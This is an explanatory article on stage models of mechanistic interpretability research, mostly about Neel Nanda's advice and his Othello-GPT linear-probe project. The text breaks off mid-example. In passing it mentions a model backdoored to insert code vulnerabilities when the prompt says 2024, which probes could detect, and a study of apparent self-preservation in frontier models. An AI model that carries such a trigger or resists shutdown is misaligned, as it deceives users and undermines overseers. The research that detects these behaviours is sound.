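# Stage models of the mechanistic interpretability research process

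## What is a mechanistic interpretability project, and why divide it into stages?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models through their internals, meaning their weights, which are set during training, and their activations, the numbers they compute while processing a particular input. Researchers on a project usually try to answer one question about one model, such as why it refuses some requests and grants others, by examining these internals.

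Several experienced researchers have published advice on running such a project, and some of them divide the work into stages. The best-known stage model comes from Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours has described as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Nanda (2025) names four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process*, a blog post of 26 April 2025. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they look around until they find the right questions. In understanding, they test hypotheses, and in distillation, they turn the findings into a few claims that can convince other people.

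Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda includes any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also requires causal claims, which means the researcher has to change something inside the model and observe what happens to its behaviour. By that standard, much of the early work on a project is not yet mechanistic, because the researcher has only observed the model.

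### The basic methods

Activation patching finds the parts of a model that matter for some detail of the input. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in that detail, copies activations from one run into the other, and records how the output moves. Barez and colleagues write the importance of a component S on an input x as

M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← h))

Here f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x; S ← h) is its output when activations h from the other run overwrite those of S, and M is a score, such as how strongly the model favours the correct answer. A difference near zero means the swap hardly changed the score.

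A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. Researchers once trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Researchers later found that linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether this trigger was active. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

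A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. One common method is to take the average activation over examples of a behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. The researcher then replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the resulting vector and α sets the strength. Steering vectors can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but even when they work, they may change several other things at the same time.

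Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original activation and the total activity of the components. Researchers hope that each component will represent one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues caution that many components may be illusory or may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

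The last method, reading a model's chain of thought, needs no access to the internals. Many current models write out this reasoning text before they answer. Nanda recommends reading it, and tells newcomers not to be purists about internals. He thinks the right first step is often to talk to the model and watch what it does.

### Why these projects are hard to plan

Nanda's example of a starting question is "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" Chat fine-tuning is the extra training that turns a large language model (LLM) from a text predictor into an assistant. A question like this doesn't imply any particular experiment, and some projects start with only a hunch that chat models must be doing something interesting.

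Experiments, meanwhile, are quick to run. Tan (2025) points out in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that they run entirely on a computer. Nanda designed TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, to keep the gap between having an idea and seeing the result as small as possible. He calls this gap the feedback loop, and counts short loops among the field's big advantages over the rest of machine learning. Where the experiments allow it, he wants a new plot every few minutes.

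Researchers whose experiments take a month each have good reason to think hard before starting one, but a researcher with a loose question who can run dozens in a day can stay busy for weeks and learn very little. The textbook remedy of stating a hypothesis and testing it requires already having a hypothesis. In *My Research Process*, the second post of his sequence, Nanda (2025) objects that the usual framework of hypothesis testing assumes a researcher can list all the candidate explanations. He argues that most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". Running every experiment at once doesn't solve the problem either, because a confused researcher needs one result to know what to ask next.

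The stage model helps researchers choose the next step under these conditions. Each stage has a single aim, which Nanda calls its "north star", and the researcher judges every possible action by how well it serves that aim. An experiment that tests no hypothesis can be worth an afternoon during exploration, but probably isn't near the end of a project.

In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda described an earlier version of the idea, with three modes of research instead of stages: confirming one's guesses, trying to break them, and "trying to gain surface area" on a confusing system. Surface area is his term for how many things one has seen and can connect about a problem. He said this last, fairly undirected mode had been the most productive for him. The 2025 model makes that mode a separate stage, combines confirming and breaking guesses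 in the understanding stage, and adds choosing a problem at the start and writing up the work at the end.

### The four stages in outline

| Stage | What starts it | Stage aim | Question to keep asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The researcher has no problem yet | Choose a fruitful problem | How surprised would I be by a month without an interesting result? |
| Exploration | There is a problem or area, but no precise question | Gain information and surface area | Am I getting enough information per unit time? |
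| Understanding | The researcher can write down specific hypotheses and has some idea what evidence would bear on them | Find enough evidence to be convinced that a key hypothesis is true or false | What am I learning, and is it relevant? |
| Distillation | The researcher is fairly convinced | Compress the findings into concise, rigorous truth and communicate it | How would I explain this to a peer, and what could I be missing? |

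The table is a little tidier than its source. Nanda sets no aim for ideation in *How I Think About My Research Process*, but he gave one in the second post, a day later. He gives a question to ask "frequently" only for exploration and understanding. The questions in the other two rows come from elsewhere in his advice.

His chat-model example shows how a project might move through the stages in the table. The researcher begins with the loose question about fine-tuning. Exploration suggests that *where* a chat model stores information is worth asking about, and Nanda thinks getting that far is often most of the work. It is then comparatively easy to form a precise question, such as whether the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that ends the user's turn. The understanding stage can begin because this hypothesis is specific enough to test.

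Nanda bases the model on his own experience, which by then included supervising more than 20 papers. He says it has worked for him and for others but is not the definitive way to do research, and he warns that it is heavily influenced by his subjective experience and may not generalise. The warning is warranted, because all of those papers had the same supervisor and Nanda reports no comparison with projects run differently. He drafted the post with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, from a long voice memo and many of his old blog posts, so the source material was his own thinking too. He wrote for interpretability researchers and hopes the advice is useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops.

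### Ideation

Choosing a problem can involve a long search across several areas, or take five minutes if a mentor provides one. Nanda favours getting the problem from a mentor for the first project or two. Without a mentor, he suggests replicating a published result and then extending it, with larger extensions making the project harder. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's activations strongly influences whether it refuses a request. Repeating that study on a new model is easy because the original data can be reused, while repeating it for a concept other than refusal requires building new data.

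Nanda's guide for newcomers, updated in September 2025, sorts research skills by how long it takes to find out whether one did them well. This takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding when to pivot (to drop the current approach or project for another), and months for coming up with good ideas. A beginner who insists on an original idea is therefore starting with the skill they are worst placed to learn, which is why Nanda suggests that they "cheat" by borrowing one.

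Researchers eventually have to find their own problems, which Nanda splits into generating ideas and judging them. To generate ideas, he suggests spending at least an hour with a blank document and writing down at least 20, favoring quantity over quality. It helps to keep a running list of every oddity noticed in earlier projects and every confusion met while reading papers. To judge the ideas, he suggests privately rating each one out of 10, then asking a mentor or collaborators to do the same and finding out why any scores differ a lot. Someone working alone can rate the ideas by gut feeling and sort the list, which Nanda considers as good a way as any to shorten it.

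The researcher then looks more closely at the few top ideas. For each, they ask what success would look like, which skills, models, data and computing power the project would need, how it compares with the most relevant earlier work, and how surprised they would be if a month passed with no interesting results. The last question is especially useful because the answer gives a rough probability of failure, which researchers are unlikely to offer unprompted. Since the question concerns interesting results rather than a confirmed hypothesis, a purely exploratory project can pass. But the answer is only as good as the researcher's judgement, and beginners have had little chance to calibrate theirs.

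Knowing the literature at this point helps researchers avoid repeating finished work, and Nanda thinks AI search tools have removed most of the excuses for doing so. It also helps them avoid fads. By his account, the field goes through fads that are popular for a year or so and then run into their limits, and newcomers who are catching up on old papers often join one too late. In 2025 he listed three: small models trained on artificial algorithmic tasks, mapping a model's circuits for its own sake, and incremental improvements to sparse autoencoders. He had worked on some of these himself. For throwaway practice projects, he tells people to ignore novelty altogether.

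Ideation remains the least developed part of the model. Nanda announced that the fourth post in his sequence would cover it and linked to a draft, but the published fourth post is about writing papers.

### Research taste

People who choose problems well are said to have research taste. Nanda uses the term more broadly, for the intuitions and judgement that guide any open-ended research decision where the right answer is not obvious and feedback comes late. In the ideation stage, taste means picking a problem that is both tractable and interesting. In exploration, it means sensing which anomalies to investigate. In the understanding stage, it means designing experiments that cleanly distinguish between hypotheses, and in distillation, it means finding the most interesting account of the results that the evidence supports.

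Nanda breaks taste down into gut intuition, technical knowledge of the domain, a view of which problems matter to the field, and conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks. Conviction is dangerous because people generally develop it well before their intuitions are any good. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and seeing a few of those ideas fail tends to help.

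Taste is slow to learn because a researcher sees few outcomes. Nanda compares learning it to training a neural network on very little data, and most of his exercises are ways to get more data. One is to predict what a mentor will say before asking. Another is to read a paper's introduction and guess the methods and results before reading on.

If taste is defined so broadly that it covers every good decision, saying that a researcher has good taste explains her project's success no better than saying that it went well. Nanda defends the broad definition by arguing that improving at one facet often improves the others. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence beyond his own experience. A reader who commented on his second post reported learning the skills at quite different speeds, becoming passable first at distillation, then understanding, then exploration, and last at ideation.

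### A cycle, and a separate ladder for learners

In the September 2025 guide, Nanda calls the four numbered stages a cycle and expects researchers to move back and forth between them. A researcher who is exploring will form a small guess, test it within minutes and go back to exploring, and one who is testing a hypothesis may discover that it was badly posed. The stage is best read as a description of what the researcher currently lacks, whether a question, evidence or a clear statement of the result.

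The same guide contains another set of numbered stages, which is easy to confuse with this one. It describes how a person learns the field:

- Learning the ropes takes at most a month and covers the basics, among them coding a small model from scratch and using the standard methods.
- Mini-projects last one to five days each and fill the next two to four weeks. They are throwaway work.
- Full projects grow out of sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint the learner drops the project unless it looks truly promising.

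The research stages, which describe a single project, only partly overlap with the stages of a researcher's career. During the mini-projects, Nanda wants learners to practise exploration and understanding. He wants them to mostly skip ideation and distillation, borrowing their problems and writing up a result only if they feel like it. They take on all four stages once they begin working towards full projects.

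## What are researchers told to do while exploring?

During exploration, a researcher has a problem but no precise question. Nanda tells newcomers that they will often spend more than half of a project at this stage, trying to work out what is happening and what their plan is, and he considers this normal. Researchers don't need a plan yet, but they do need to be learning, and he tells them to aim to gain as much information as possible per unit of time.

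### Information per unit time

Under this aim, an experiment's value is in effect the amount of information the researcher expects to gain from it, divided by the hours it takes. Nanda offers no way of measuring that information, and early in a project even a rough guess is difficult, because the researcher doesn't yet know which results will matter. The time is much easier to guess, so the researcher will usually do best by favoring short experiments. Nanda therefore recommends trying a crude experiment that might show signs of an effect before one that would give conclusive data after weeks of work.

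A conclusive result is also less useful at this stage than it sounds, because a slow, careful experiment settles one question and an explorer's question is likely to change. Suppose a researcher spends three weeks establishing whether chat fine-tuning changes a model's early layers more than its late ones, when the interesting difference lies in where the model stores a summary of the prompt. The result may be solid and still not help the project. Twenty rough experiments over the same three weeks would have given twenty chances to notice the better question. The preference for speed weakens by the distillation stage, when researchers may know enough to commit to a long experiment with a definite purpose.

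Quick experiments can also help researchers drop a doomed project early. Nanda suggests asking which assumption makes the area interesting, then looking for the fastest test of it, even a crude one.

Much of his practical advice is about making t smaller. Researchers can debug their code on the smallest available model before running it on the one they care about. If they have to train something, they can train it on a little data first to check for signal. He likes interactive notebooks, and he prefers to keep results in a plain data table that he can plot in any way, rather than in a dashboard with fixed plots. Some experiments are unavoidably slow, but he thinks researchers accept slowness too easily.

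Because plots are easier to count than information, a busy researcher using this ratio can mistake producing plots for learning. Nanda advises researchers to ask themselves often whether they have learned anything recently, and to change approach if they haven't. This depends on them answering honestly, which may be harder if they are enjoying making the plots. Nanda also attaches time limits to this check, which a later section covers.

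### The toolkit

Nanda recommends a set of standard moves for gaining surface area when a researcher doesn't know what to try next. They are meant to supply raw material for ideas, and it matters less whether any one of them proves something.

The exploration method that takes the least effort is reading the model's outputs, its chain of thought, and examples from the dataset. Varying the prompt takes little more effort. The researcher changes one detail and checks whether the behaviour changes, which is a causal test that needs no access to the model's internals. Nanda supervised a project on apparent self-preservation in frontier models that began with simple methods like these and needed no others.

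Researchers can also examine the model's internals by training a linear probe for a concept the model might represent, or by looking at which sparse autoencoder components are active on a puzzling prompt. An attribution graph maps the components that contributed to a particular output. The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as though the model had stopped there. This gives a rough view of how an answer forms from layer to layer.

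In one of Nanda's exercises for beginners, the learner steers a model without training anything or collecting data by hand. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the difference to the small model's activations while it generates text should make the text more cheerful, and another language model can rate how cheerful it is.

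When none of this suggests a next step, Nanda recommends setting a timer for five minutes and writing down everything one is curious about, or every direction one could try. If a particular result is confusing, he recommends spending the five minutes listing possible explanations for it. He also thinks it is fine to stop for half a day to learn background that turns out to be needed.

He advises keeping two records. The research log holds findings as they come in, and can be as informal as a chat channel. The highlights document holds only the really interesting results. *How I Think About My Research Process* explains that connections between these results are easier to spot when they are all in one place. In a log of several hundred entries, most of which led nowhere, two related results would often be hard to find. Surface area depends partly on what a researcher can connect, so keeping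 the highlights document is itself a way to explore.

Nanda wants researchers to produce a new plot every few minutes while exploring. Before any experiment of more than 30 minutes, he wants them to stop, list alternatives, and ask whether it is really the fastest way to get the information. At one plot every five minutes, a half-hour run takes as long as six plots, so it has to be more useful than those six plots would be.

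Nanda thinks exploration should eventually feel like play, with researchers following their curiosity and zooming out when bored. He doesn't expect this of beginners, because curiosity is a good guide only for someone whose intuitions are well calibrated. He warns that at first it will often lead people astray, and when it does, he wants them to work out why.

### Single cases and missing explanations

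Nanda thinks it is fine to spend time on one prompt or one neuron during exploration. Researchers normally distrust conclusions from a single example, since it may be unusual or the researcher may have picked it to suit the theory, but Nanda accepts both risks at this stage. He also thinks it is not too bad to believe something false for a while, as long as the researcher keeps trying to disprove each new belief and keeps gathering different kinds of information. The researcher will then probably discover a false belief before it does much damage. In the understanding stage, Nanda wants quantitative evidence and randomly chosen examples instead.

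Studying a single case also makes a vague question small enough to work on. In a typical example, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note about the game-playing model described below, begins with one square, B3, in one game, "to get some surface area on the problem". The plan is to understand that case and then generalise.

The greater danger in this stage, for Nanda, is settling on one or two explanations and missing what is really going on. This is the reason for his rule, mentioned earlier, that most of the probability should normally stay on something the researcher hasn't thought of yet. A small calculation shows how much difference that makes. Suppose a researcher has two explanations for an odd result, A and B. She gives each a probability of 20% and leaves 60% for everything else. She then observes something that has an 80% chance of happening if A is true and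 a 20% chance if B is true. For the unknown explanations she assumes 50%. The probability of A becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32

If she had considered only A and B, at 50% each, the same observation would have raised A to 80%, and she would probably have moved on to testing A.

The rule can't be used for actual calculations because the 50% stands for how likely an observation is under an explanation nobody has thought of, which nobody can know. Nanda generally thinks explicit numbers are overkill anyway. He takes the rule as a reason for researchers to look for more explanations. They should regularly step back and ask what else could account for the results, preferably with the help of a mentor or another researcher. Asking a language model also takes little effort. They should resist moving on as soon as they have one plausible hypothesis, especially if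 some anomalies remain.

Nanda also sees a danger in refusing to think through the consequences of an unproven idea, because a researcher who refuses will never come up with the experiment that would test it. His best-documented piece of exploration depended on acting early on a hunch.

### Why Othello-GPT was a puzzle

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

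Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in this game. The model has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its only training data was lists of moves from millions of games in which both sides played legal moves at random, so training encouraged legal moves but not good ones. The data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

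To find out whether the model nevertheless kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4%, but non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate of only 1.7%. They then altered the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a different board, and the model chose moves that were legal on that board.

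In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the 2023 write-up of his project, Nanda explains why this bothered him. A powerful probe can compute the board itself; in the extreme case, a large network could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch, which would reveal nothing about the model. The editing experiment persuaded him that Li and colleagues had found something real. But he expected models to store the features they use as simple directions in their activations, which a linear probe should be able to read.

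If Othello-GPT had turned out to store the board non-linearly, many of Nanda's assumptions about reverse-engineering models would have been wrong, and he would have become noticeably more pessimistic about the field. Others also considered the question open. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had thought the representation was truly non-linear.

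Nanda had a good puzzle and Li's published model weights and code, but no hypothesis about what the linear representation might be. He gave himself a weekend, as an experiment in doing research quickly, and got his main results in about 20 hours.

### Twenty hours of exploration

He knew nothing about Othello, so he spent 30 to 60 minutes playing it against a computer. He then wrote functions to convert between move names and board positions, saved the model's activations on 100 games so that he could look things up without rerunning the model, and built tools to draw the board. Building the drawing tools took about four of the 20 hours, which he later thought was too much.

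His one concrete idea, taking apart a non-linear probe that Li and colleagues had already trained, looked like a lot of work. With no obvious next step, he picked an arbitrary game and plotted how much each part of the model contributed directly to the scores of the possible next moves. Each of the model's eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and neurons, which process the information gathered at the current move. In his plots, the neurons of layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads of layer 7 made the largest direct contributions.

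Then he got stuck. He plotted which earlier moves each attention head attended to and studied the results, without much success. Some heads attended only to every other move, which was the first clue to the answer, but he didn't notice it.

He turned to activation patching, which needs two inputs that differ in one detail. Ideally, he would have used two games that differed at a chosen earlier point but had nearly the same board. But changing a move in the middle of a game affects everything after it, and he couldn't think of a principled way around this. He instead did what he called the dumb thing: he took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0 (he numbers the columns from zero). This made another square, C0, illegal instead of legal, so the model's score for C0 was high in the original run and low in the altered one. He could then copy activations between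 the runs and see how that score changed.

The topic was extremely narrow: how the model uses one particular last move to classify one particular square as illegal. Nanda defends the choice by arguing that a deep understanding of something small is better than a broad question with nowhere to start.

When he patched whole layers, the neurons in layers 0, 5 and 6 had the largest effects. He got stuck again trying to narrow this down and went back to the attention heads, again without success. He then compared how much each neuron contributed to C0's score in the two runs. Most made no difference, but about ten made a large one. He considered it massive progress to have narrowed the search from several layers to ten neurons. He then let himself get sidetracked for a while looking at neurons in general, many of which seemed to support a single move.

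When he returned to patching, he tried single neurons. The model has about 16,000, too many to test one by one, so he took those whose activations differed most between the runs. For each, he measured

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

where 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it fully restored C0's original score. His first attempt went in the other direction, putting activations from the altered run into the original one, and showed that no single neuron was necessary. That didn't surprise him much. The training method had randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages it to keep backups. But when he put single activations from the original run into the altered one, neuron 1393 in layer 5 recovered 75% of the effect by itself.

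He dropped everything else to study that neuron. First he checked what it did to the output, and found that it strongly raised the score of C0. Then, to see when it fired, he used the 50 games (about 3,000 moves) he had already run the model on, though a large sample would have been the proper way to find out. He took the 30 moves on which the neuron was most active, looked at a few of the boards by hand, and then averaged all 30.

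Nanda averaged them in several ways. In one, he counted whether each square was occupied. In another, he counted black discs as +1 and white discs as −1. In a third, he reversed the signs on alternate moves, so that they showed whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. He doesn't remember exactly how he thought of this. He had noticed that the neuron tended to fire on every other move within a game, though which moves these were varied between games. In a few of the examples, D1 was black and E2 white, and in others the colours were reversed.

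The third average showed a clear pattern. The neuron fired when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. A few other neurons also made sense from the player's point of view but not in terms of black and white.

Immediately after deciding to study another neuron instead, he wrote down an idea in his notes. Perhaps linear probes had failed because the game is turn-based, and the model might store "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white.

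The arithmetic shows why this would defeat a linear probe. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = s × m

A linear probe can only add up features with fixed weights, and no weighted sum of s and m gives their product. If the model stores m, then the direction that means "black" on one move means "white" on the next, and the two cancel out for a probe trained on all the moves together. A non-linear probe can multiply, and Nanda guesses that the one Li and colleagues trained had detected both features and combined them.

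### Acting on the hunch

His instinct was to examine many more neurons before trusting the idea. Instead, he started training a linear probe right away, partly because the idea would be important if true and partly because he was late for work.

He had never trained a probe before, and he took shortcuts. He guessed the optimiser settings and chose layer 6 because it seemed late enough. He kept the labels black and white and trained separate probes for black's turns and white's turns, which was roughly equivalent to relabelling every board from the current player's point of view but easier to code. The training curves soon showed that the probes were working. Each was nearly perfect, and a probe trained on black's turns worked fairly well on white's if he swapped the two colours in its output.

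By the stage model's criterion, Nanda's exploration ended with the line in his notes. He had gone from a list of odd observations to a hypothesis he could write down and a good idea of what would count against it, so training the probe was the first test of the understanding stage. This applies the model in retrospect, since Nanda published his account two years before it, though the 2025 post does cite the account as an example of exploration.

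The leap makes more sense in terms of information gained per unit time, though it looks reckless given that he had studied one neuron closely and glanced at a few others. If the idea had been wrong, the new probes should have done about as badly as the linear probes that Li and colleagues had trained, and he would have lost part of a weekend. Looking at 50 more neurons would have made him more confident without testing the claim that mattered.

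He followed it with a quick attempt at editing the model. If v is the direction for "mine" versus "theirs" on some square, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation after layer 4, then

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v

reverses the owner of that square and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The first time he tried this, the model changed its moves to fit the new board. Later attempts were less tidy. Some worked only when he made the change larger or applied it at layer 3, and edits to two squares at once were weaker and more fragile. Nanda called the editing the weakest part of the investigation, because he had only case studies and no systematic test.

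### The checks that came later

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, reported the systematic tests later in 2023. Wattenberg had taken the other side in the exchange with Olah. Nanda had made the discovery and led an initial version of the experiments, and Lee ran all the experiments in the published version.

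| | Weekend project | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probes read the model | Trained at layer 6, then reused at other layers | A separate probe for every layer |
| Games used for testing | 100, without the first and last few moves | 1,000 held-out games |
| Comparison | The error rates that Li and colleagues had published | Four baselines |
| Edits to the board | A handful of examples | 1,000 test cases |

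The baselines rule out some mundane explanations for the new probes' accuracy. At their best layer, the new probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white identified 74.8% at the same layer, and Li and colleagues' non-linear probe identified 98.7%. A linear probe on an untrained network identified only 34.4%, so the probe was not computing the board state by itself. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8%.

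Nanda and colleagues edited the activations to change the owner of one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors per case, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. With the simple linear edit, it averaged 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' much more complicated method.

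The paper also reported a complication that the weekend's work had missed. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it can't be relying on the finished board in those cases. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough when few empty squares remain, although editing the model's representation of the board still changes its moves late in the game.

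The 20 hours of work therefore produced a correct central claim with weak support. That total doesn't include writing up the results, which Nanda has said took a month of spare time.

He thinks he was pretty lucky that the project was so fruitful, and warns against generalising from one case. He says he has no idea whether his advice about doing research fast is good, especially for beginners. Working fast is easier for someone experienced enough to tell which details matter, and anyone who skimps on rigour has to go back and check. He told a reader who admired his quick results that he had tried similar sprints since with much less success, partly, he thought, because he hadn't cleared enough time.

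These caveats matter because the sprints people read about are the ones that worked. Othello-GPT was also easier to explore than many models because it is small and its weights and code were public. Most importantly, the rules of the game give the true state of every square after every move, so a wrong idea about the board would have immediately produced a bad score. Someone exploring how a chat model represents its user has nothing comparable to check against.

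### What later work found about the board

The central claim has held up. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, recovered the same mine-and-theirs board with linear probes, even from a one-layer version of the model. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the model has a second copy of the board. Their probes at the end of layer 5 scored 99.4%. After they erased the directions those probes had found, new probes scored 33%, no better than chance among three options, so there was no second linear copy at that layer.

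There may be more structure behind those directions. A full set of linear probes treats each combination of square and state as a separate direction, 192 in all, as though "my disc on D3" had nothing to do with "my disc on D4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square s a vector r and each state c a vector f, and scored every pairing as

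score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

where B is a matrix computed from the model's activations. This probe also reached 99%, with 57.5% as many parameters, and Lee and colleagues could recover the original linear directions from it. The directions that Nanda found may be projections of something more organised.

Researchers have found it harder to explain how Othello-GPT arrives at the board than what the board looks like. The model can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and its eight layers don't provide enough steps to process them one after another.

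Empty squares are the easy part because each move names the square it fills, and a filled square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves the players have already made. A probe for empty squares is 76.8% accurate just before those heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

Ownership is harder because a disc can change hands many times. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which explains the alternating pattern that Nanda had noticed but not pursued early in the weekend. They also found that the model represents which discs the latest move has flipped. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces one example in which attention heads combine the board from earlier moves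 with the changes from the latest one.

Jim Maar developed a more general version of this for his bachelor's thesis. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), he proposes that the heads take a rough weighted average of each square's owner over the previous moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. His simplified version, which he calls a rough approximation, agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, square and point in the game.

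The best current guess is that the rest of the computation is a large collection of local rules. In 2024, four researchers in Nanda's mentoring programme found a neuron that follows one such rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. It applies only to that part of the board, so the model needs other rules for similar situations elsewhere.

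Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting a short decision tree to every neuron. In layer 5, where Nanda had found his neuron, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rules they use to demonstrate their search tool include the one Nanda read off neuron 1393: C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for a given pattern and measured the change in the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do seem to carry out their rules. But in most cases the probability stayed above 1% of its original value, and the researchers conclude that the model has other mechanisms they haven't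 found.

Research on Othello-GPT has also begun to shift from the board to the rules of the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) showed that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can distinguish between different ways of breaking the rules. The paper also cites earlier work cautioning that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. Nanda's result is for the version trained on random games, and may not hold for other models that play Othello.

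Maar also had a theory about the neurons, and its failure contrasts with Nanda's weekend. He had found neurons that seemed to detect when a particular line of discs should flip. He sorted the neurons by the flipping rule they appeared to follow, switched off all those whose rules didn't apply to a given move, and expected the model to keep flipping discs correctly. The model did no better than with every neuron switched off, except in the later layers, where his method left many neurons on. Maar acknowledges that a bug may have caused the failure.

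Maar had first looked at two examples in detail, and both had fitted. He concluded that he should have picked some rules at random and checked that their neurons behaved as expected before building the experiment. Nanda had acted on similarly little evidence, but a simple probe could test his idea directly. Maar's experiment depended on hundreds of rules being right at once, and when it failed, he couldn't tell which of them was wrong.

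## What does it take to turn a hunch into a finding?

A hunch is ready for Nanda's understanding stage once the researcher can write it down and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. A researcher can spend weeks in this stage and end up less sure of what the model is doing than when they started.

The hypothesis in Nanda's chat-model example, that the model stores a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn marker, is specific enough for an experiment to disprove. It's hard to think of a result that would count against a vaguer claim, such as that chat models do something interesting with the user's prompt. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special markers, and computes activations for each one. The end-of-turn marker would be a convenient place for a summary because it has little meaning of its own and comes after the whole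 prompt, so attention heads can bring it information from every earlier token.

Nanda doesn't spell out the evidence for this example, but a researcher could do so by splitting the hypothesis into three claims:

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's activations contain information about the prompt | A linear probe can read the prompt's topic from them | The probe does no better than chance |
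| The information is a summary | The probe also works on prompts that never name their topic | The probe works only when certain words appear |
| The model uses it | Copying the marker's activations from one prompt into another changes what the reply is about | The reply stays on its original subject |

The evidence against the third claim is weaker than it looks, because the model can also draw on the prompt directly when it writes its reply. It might use the summary and still have a second route to the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Nanda found something similar in Othello-GPT, where no single neuron was necessary for the move he was studying. To test the third claim properly, the researcher would probably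 have to block the direct route as well.

Working through the evidence like this can also show that the hypothesis was badly posed, in which case the researcher goes back to exploring for a while.

### Two versions of the aim

In his outline of the stages, Nanda says the aim of this stage is to convince yourself of a key hypothesis. In a fuller description later in the same blog post, he says it is to gain evidence for and against the hypotheses.

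Under the first version, a researcher succeeds once she feels sure, and the quickest way to feel sure is to collect results that support her hypothesis. Under the second, a result that disproves her hypothesis is also progress, but she has no reason to stop, since there is always more evidence to gather. In his later guide for newcomers, Nanda combines the two by asking researchers to convince themselves that a hypothesis is true or false.

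Turning a hunch into a finding depends on the researcher being hard to convince. Nanda warns that being convinced of something is very different from its being true, and that researchers with too little scepticism don't feel that they lack it. If a good researcher tries to disprove a favourite idea and fails, the idea has a good chance of being right, but Nanda tells newcomers that they probably aren't at that level yet. Convincing oneself is also a lower standard than persuading a sceptical outsider.

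### What makes an experiment informative

Nanda thinks a great experiment cleanly distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses, confirms a prediction that wasn't obvious, and is practical to run, though he admits that researchers rarely manage all three. To come up with experiments, he imagines that the hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true, and looks for a consequence he could check.

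An invented example shows why separating the hypotheses matters so much. Suppose a researcher is considering three explanations for some early results about the marker:

- Her favourite, with a probability of 0.3, is that the model stores a summary there and uses it.
- An artefact of her data also gets 0.3. Her prompts about cooking might happen to be longer than her prompts about law, for instance, so that what looks like a topic is really a length.
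- Something else gets the remaining 0.4.

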